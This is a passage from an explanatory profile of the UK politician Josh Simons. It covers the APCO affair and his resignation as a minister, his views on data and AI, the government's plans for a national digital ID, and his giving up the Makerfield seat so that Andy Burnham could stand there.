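Starmer referred Simons to Sir Laurie Magnus, the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, on 23 February. MPs from several parties asked why Simons was still in his job and why the inquiry would not cover Labour Together as a whole. Darren Jones, answering for the government, said the adviser could investigate only sitting ministers, so suspending Simons would have stopped the process. He also said the government could not investigate a private organisation without a legal basis, according to Hansard's *Labour Together and APCO Worldwide* (2026). Some MPs doubted that ministers could judge the matter fairly, because Labour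 Together had supported so many of them. Jones himself had used staff seconded from Labour Together while in opposition, which he said he had declared properly.

During the same session, an MP read out a message that Simons had accidentally sent to a WhatsApp group of Labour MPs. In it, Simons said the civil servants had found that he "had not broken the code". Jones told the House that the civil servants had made no such judgement.

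### What the Independent Adviser decided

The Ministerial Code requires ministers to follow rules of conduct, including being truthful and open. The adviser tells the Prime Minister whether a minister has kept to the code while in office. In his letter of 27 February, Magnus (2026) therefore examined the events surrounding Simons's hiring of APCO in 2023 only to decide whether Simons, as a minister, had told the truth about them. He did not rule on whether Simons should have hired APCO.

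Magnus tested three claims by Simons: that he hired APCO specifically to investigate a possible hack, that he did not intend it to scrutinise British newspaper journalists, and that he was shocked to find one of them in the report and had the references removed. Magnus was satisfied that Simons made these claims in good faith and saw "no basis" for finding a breach.

Simons conceded to Magnus that the terms agreed with APCO were wider than he had understood, and that he had confirmed the appointment too hastily and without legal advice. This weakens his earlier complaint that APCO went beyond its brief, since at least some of the wider work may have been within the terms. It doesn't contradict his claim that he never intended that work. Magnus drew no conclusions about APCO.

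The denial also covered only newspaper reporters, and Holden was an author and investigator. The January 2024 email, which became public only after Magnus had reported, clearly shows that Simons was expecting a report on Holden. In his resignation letter, Simons defended his concern about Holden's book and did not apologise for it.

Magnus raised reputational damage because, under the Code, ministers stay in office only while they have the Prime Minister's confidence, even if they have broken no rule. He said the controversy was distracting Simons from his duties and requiring colleagues to defend him. He left Starmer to decide whether Simons should stay.

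### The resignation and what followed

Simons resigned the next day, giving up his work on digital ID. He welcomed the finding and said he had never sought to smear the newspaper reporters, but that staying would distract from the government's work. He called APCO's treatment of Pogrund "a disgrace". In *Letter from the Prime Minister to Josh Simons MP* (10 Downing Street, 2026), Starmer accepted the resignation "with sadness" and confirmed that there had been no breach. Rea was less sympathetic in *Josh Simons resigns without apologising* (2026), and noted that the letters came out after 5pm on a Saturday while war in Iran dominated the news.

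The public relations industry's trade body had begun an inquiry into APCO before Simons resigned, and APCO had said at the time that it was reviewing the project internally. In May, Democracy for Sale alleged in *Labour Together PR firm tried to destroy crucial evidence* that Harper had told a contractor to destroy material on the project after company lawyers ordered staff to preserve it. The contractor reported this to the Serious Fraud Office, and APCO took the contractor to arbitration. The Labour MP John McDonnell put the allegation in a parliamentary motion and called for an independent inquiry. Harper has since left APCO. Democracy for Sale does not accuse Simons of any part in the alleged destruction.

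Labour Together renamed itself ThinkLabour that spring. By then Phillips was calling APCO's work "indefensible". He later left to become deputy chief of staff to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, as Shone reports in *Labour’s biggest donors backed Burnham for PM, disclosures reveal* (2026).

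## What did he do as an MP and minister, and why did he leave Parliament?

Labour's National Executive Committee, the party's governing body, chose Simons as its candidate for Makerfield in the July 2024 general election. He won 18,202 votes (45.2%) and beat Reform UK by 5,399 votes. As a backbencher he belonged to the Labour Growth Group, which presses for policies to speed up economic growth, and served as a parliamentary private secretary (PPS), an unpaid aide to a minister. In October 2024 he criticised Westminster's reliance on X, Elon Musk's social network. He joined the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee the same month but left after seven weeks, according to TheyWorkForYou.

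### What he said about data and AI

In early 2025, Simons explained his views on data in a speech on the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* reproduces the speech from Hansard, the official record of debates. He described data as the information people choose to record to make decisions with. That choice involves judging which risks to take, and he thought politicians had avoided this responsibility by giving new regulators wide discretion. As a result, he said, Britain avoided failures "on 1,000 small things" but missed bigger successes.

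He wanted more risk in healthcare. He wanted the public to own and control anonymised datasets covering the whole population, which the health service would use to improve care as well as for research. He asked "whose interests does the privacy lobby serve?" and gave the example of an elderly constituent who had struggled for weeks to see her GP. He did not think she would mind her data being in one of these datasets if it got her an appointment sooner.

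Labour Together's own polling gives this mixed support, since most voters liked the idea of AI helping hospitals plan but far fewer trusted government with their data. Simons also named encryption as a way to anonymise records, but encryption alone does not do this, because anyone with the key can still read the patient's name. Anonymising records means removing such details, and even then a rare combination of age, illness and postcode may identify someone.

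Social media was a "rare exception" where he thought the country should worry more about risk. He said platforms collected data on "unthinking scrolling" to sell advertising, and that this harmed children and public debate. He supported digital age checks and a provision in the Bill to give researchers access to technology companies' data on online safety.

He was mostly optimistic about AI itself. He was glad that the Bill concentrated on public services rather than "killer robots or space-age AI". He also thought the government could protect musicians, writers and other creators while encouraging AI, but did not suggest how copyright law should do this.

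### How the government planned digital ID

Simons became a junior minister in the Cabinet Office on 7 September 2025. Later that month Starmer announced a national digital ID. The government's press release, *New digital ID scheme to be rolled out across UK*, presented it mainly as a way to stop illegal working, which ministers thought encouraged migrants to cross the Channel in small boats.

Employers must already check that anyone they hire has the right to work in Britain. British citizens can show a passport or, if they have none, documents such as a birth certificate. Under the September plan, everyone who wanted a job would have needed the new ID by the end of the Parliament, in 2029 at the latest. Full Fact's *Is Labour on track to introduce mandatory digital IDs* (2026) explains that people outside work, such as pensioners, would not have needed it. The ID would have been stored on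 a person's phone and included their name, date of birth, photo and nationality or residency status.

In October the government divided the work on digital ID between two departments, as it announced in *Machinery of government* (2025). The Cabinet Office, under Darren Jones, took charge of policy and legislation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, under Liz Kendall, would design and build the system. Simons answered for the policy in Parliament that autumn as a Cabinet Office minister. On 9 January 2026 he became a minister in both departments, supporting Jones and Kendall on digital ID.

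In *Andy Burnham’s ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government, Dunlop and Rutter point out that the Home Office was a third department with a stake, because it is responsible for immigration. They say it was never clear which of the three would run the finished system and pay for it. As a junior minister in two of them, Simons could help coordinate the work but had little power to settle that question.

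### The case for a public system

Nearly 3 million people signed a petition against digital ID, and MPs debated it on 8 December. In his speech (Parallel Parliament, *Digital ID Debate*, 2025), Simons talked about constituents who had to "fight against the system" to register for a school place or get social care, and about a man he had met in a pub in Hindley who was trying to get basic information transferred from one council to another. He hardly mentioned migration. In January he also cited parents who apply for childcare and have to keep giving the government information it already has.

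His answer was a digital credential as public infrastructure, which he compared to the founding of the NHS. He was proud that the state, not private companies, would build it. He promised that it would be "inclusive", "secure" and "useful". Mentioning his book, he said he intended to make sure that "democracy controls data, not the other way around".

The main technical promise was "no centralised master database". Simons described a federated system, in which each department would keep the records it already has. If a citizen agreed, one department could ask another a specific question and receive only the answer. This is data minimisation, which means using as little personal information as a task requires. Similarly, a shop could confirm that a customer is over 18 without seeing her date of birth.

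One MP objected that this would make little difference, because a "single identifier" would still connect all the databases. Simons replied that the law would put firewalls between them and that people would control what was shared. These safeguards would limit who may use the connection without removing it.

The objection was about a real problem in the design. If a council asks the tax office about Sarah Jones, the office has to find the right Sarah Jones, who may have moved house or changed her name since it last heard from her. On 22 January the Labour MP Meg Hillier told Simons that departments had 13 different ways of recording an address. He agreed that poor data was a serious obstacle and quoted a saying from his time in AI, "garbage in, garbage out" (Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026)).

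The National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026) makes the same point about the government's existing identity work. Letting people log in to several services with one identity does not connect their records, and each service must still match the person to the right file. If every department used the same number for each person, matching would be easy, but a thief or an intrusive official could also combine the files more easily. Some countries use a different identifier in each sector, so that nobody can match a person's health and tax records by number alone. The government had not chosen between these designs when Simons promised a federated system, so MPs could not yet judge how much protection the system would give.

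### Was it still compulsory?

Less than a week after Simons took the joint post, the government dropped its plan to make the ID compulsory for right-to-work checks, as reported in Computer Weekly's *UK government backtracks on plans for mandatory digital ID*. On 15 January he had to explain the change to the Commons. Mike Wood, a Conservative, said the policy had gone "from dead cat to dead parrot" and asked what taxpayers would get for their money if nobody had to have the ID.

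In exchanges recorded in Westminster Brief's *Digital ID* (2026), Simons said that employers would have to carry out digital right-to-work checks, but that the ID itself would be "free and voluntary" and nobody would need it to use public services. One MP asked whether compulsory checks made this "a mandatory scheme by the back door".

The government later proposed that employers could accept a British or Irish biometric passport or an eVisa, the online record of a migrant's immigration status, instead of the digital ID. But it planned to stop them from relying on paper documents such as birth certificates. Simons told MPs that about 25% of UK citizens had no passport. The ID would have been optional in law, but anyone in that group who wanted a job would in practice have had to get it or pay for a passport.

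Other MPs feared that a later government would make it compulsory for everyone. Simons would not give the guarantee they asked for, but said the legislation would contain "strong safeguards". No minister could have guaranteed more, because any Parliament can change the laws of an earlier one.

MPs also doubted that the checks would stop illegal working, since employers who ignored the existing rules could ignore the new ones. Simons said that each digital check would leave a record, which would help officials find businesses that had not made any checks. This argument is reasonable for businesses that officials already know to be employers, but weaker for workers who are paid in cash and appear in no records. Dunlop and Rutter say the government never explained why employers in the shadow economy would become more careful.

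### Surveillance, hacking and exclusion

In December, Simons promised that the police would not stop people and ask for the ID ("No card, no papers, no police") and that Britain would never have a social credit system that used people's private behaviour to decide what services they could have. In January, an MP asked him to rule out giving the police access to the database for live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a list of photos. He did not rule it out, but said the system would store as little data as possible.

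That reply did not address the question, because a photo was part of the minimum. The campaign group Big Brother Watch later said the government's consultation would let the police use the ID photos to build a facial recognition database of the whole population.

The Liberal Democrat MP Caroline Voaden was more worried that the scheme would create "a massive target" for hackers (Voaden (2025), in *Watch my contribution on the Digital ID debate*). Simons said the National Cyber Security Centre would help design the protections. Keeping records in separate departments would also limit what someone could steal by breaking into one of them. But the shared parts of the system, such as the login and any common identifier, would still need strong protection.

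Simons had a better answer on exclusion, because the existing system already shuts people out. He said around 10% of citizens had no traditional form of ID, and he promised help in libraries and post offices as part of one of the government's largest digital inclusion programmes. Hillier asked for clear alternatives so that people without the ID would not get a worse service. Simons confirmed that they would keep their access to services, but on alternatives he only repeated the promise of an inclusion programme.

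Such a programme would not have reached everyone. Age UK (2026) told the government that 4.3 million people aged 65 and over do not use a smartphone and 2.1 million do not use the internet, so offline routes would have to remain.

The disagreement about cost was never resolved. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, had estimated the cost at £1.8 billion over three years. Simons rejected the figure because the government had not yet designed the system. Yet he told MPs that India's digital ID saved an estimated $10 billion a year, and that Britain could make this kind of saving. By the same reasoning, it was too early to estimate Britain's savings from a different system in a much larger country. He attributed India's savings to directing public money accurately to eligible people. A full account would also count eligible people whom the system wrongly turned away,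 a danger close to the one he had planned to study in India in 2019.

### The consultation he did not get to run

Simons resigned over the APCO affair on 28 February, before the consultation opened. Computer Weekly's *Labour MP Josh Simons to lead digital ID scheme* (2026) had said the consultation was expected in January, and Simons spent that month telling MPs it was coming soon. By the time he left, the government had decided that the ID would be free and voluntary, that right-to-work checks would be digital, and that Parliament would have to pass a law to create the system. It had put off most decisions about design and cost. James Frith took over on 3 March, and Jones launched the consultation a week later.

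The consultation document, *Making public services work for you with your digital identity* (2026), kept Simons's principles but changed the word "secure" to "trusted". It proposed an ID for British and Irish citizens and for foreign nationals with permission to be in the UK. The system would build on two existing services: GOV.UK One Login, which lets people use one account for many government services, and GOV.UK Wallet, which stores official documents on a phone. The government would consider a physical version and in-person help for people without a suitable device. According to Computer Weekly, the document also included a question about a single identifier to match records across departments, so the issue MPs had raised in December was still unresolved.

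Anyone could respond until 5 May. After that, a panel of 100 to 120 people, chosen by lottery to broadly represent the country, would hear from experts, discuss the trade-offs and make recommendations by 21 June. The panel resembled the citizen juries that Simons and Ghosh had proposed for Facebook, except that the government said from the start that its panel would "not make decisions".

### Why he gave up his seat

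Labour did very badly in the local and devolved elections of May 2026, which set off a crisis over Starmer's leadership. Simons, by then a backbencher again, called for Starmer to resign. Burnham was the obvious challenger, but Labour's leader has to be an MP and he was still mayor of Greater Manchester. Simons gave up his Makerfield seat so that Burnham could stand there, and left the Commons on 18 May.

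The seat was a risky choice because Reform had come second there in 2024, and Self (2026), in *Andy Burnham and the meaning of Makerfield*, recalls that commentators questioned it. But Burnham won the by-election on 18 June with 24,937 votes to 15,696 for Reform's Rob Kenyon, according to Green (2026), in *Andy Burnham elected MP for Makerfield with over 54 per cent*. His 54.8% share was almost ten points higher than Simons's. Labour elected him leader on 17 July, and he became Prime Minister on 20 July.

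Two days before Burnham took office, his spokesperson announced that he would cancel digital ID and put the time and money into priorities such as the cost of living. A cross-party committee of MPs had already called the scheme a "fiasco" (Reuters, *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme*, 2026). Simons had given up his seat for someone who had publicly doubted the policy from the start. Burnham had worked on the last Labour government's failed ID cards as a junior minister, and within days of Starmer's announcement he warned that the new scheme might also take up a lot of time and come to nothing.

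PoliticsHome's *Confusion In Whitehall Over Burnham Plan To Scrap Digital ID* (2026) reports that One Login, the Wallet and a planned digital driving licence would continue despite the cancellation, and that the government had already spent about £15 million on the policy. The savings were doubtful because the government had never set aside dedicated money for the scheme, which departments were supposed to pay for from their existing budgets.

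In December 2026, Britain has no national digital ID of the kind Simons promised. Employers must still check the right to work. According to the National Audit Office, 275 private firms provide identity services for this and other purposes. There is still disagreement about whether the state or these companies should provide more of the system. *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans* (Burt, 2026) describes continuing debate in September about the design of the government's wallet.

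Between May and early July, several newspapers suggested that Simons might get a job in Downing Street, possibly as head of policy. That post went to Graeme Cooke in July, and journalists reported that Simons had decided to "take a breather". In September, he confirmed to Full Fact that he had not been given the job.
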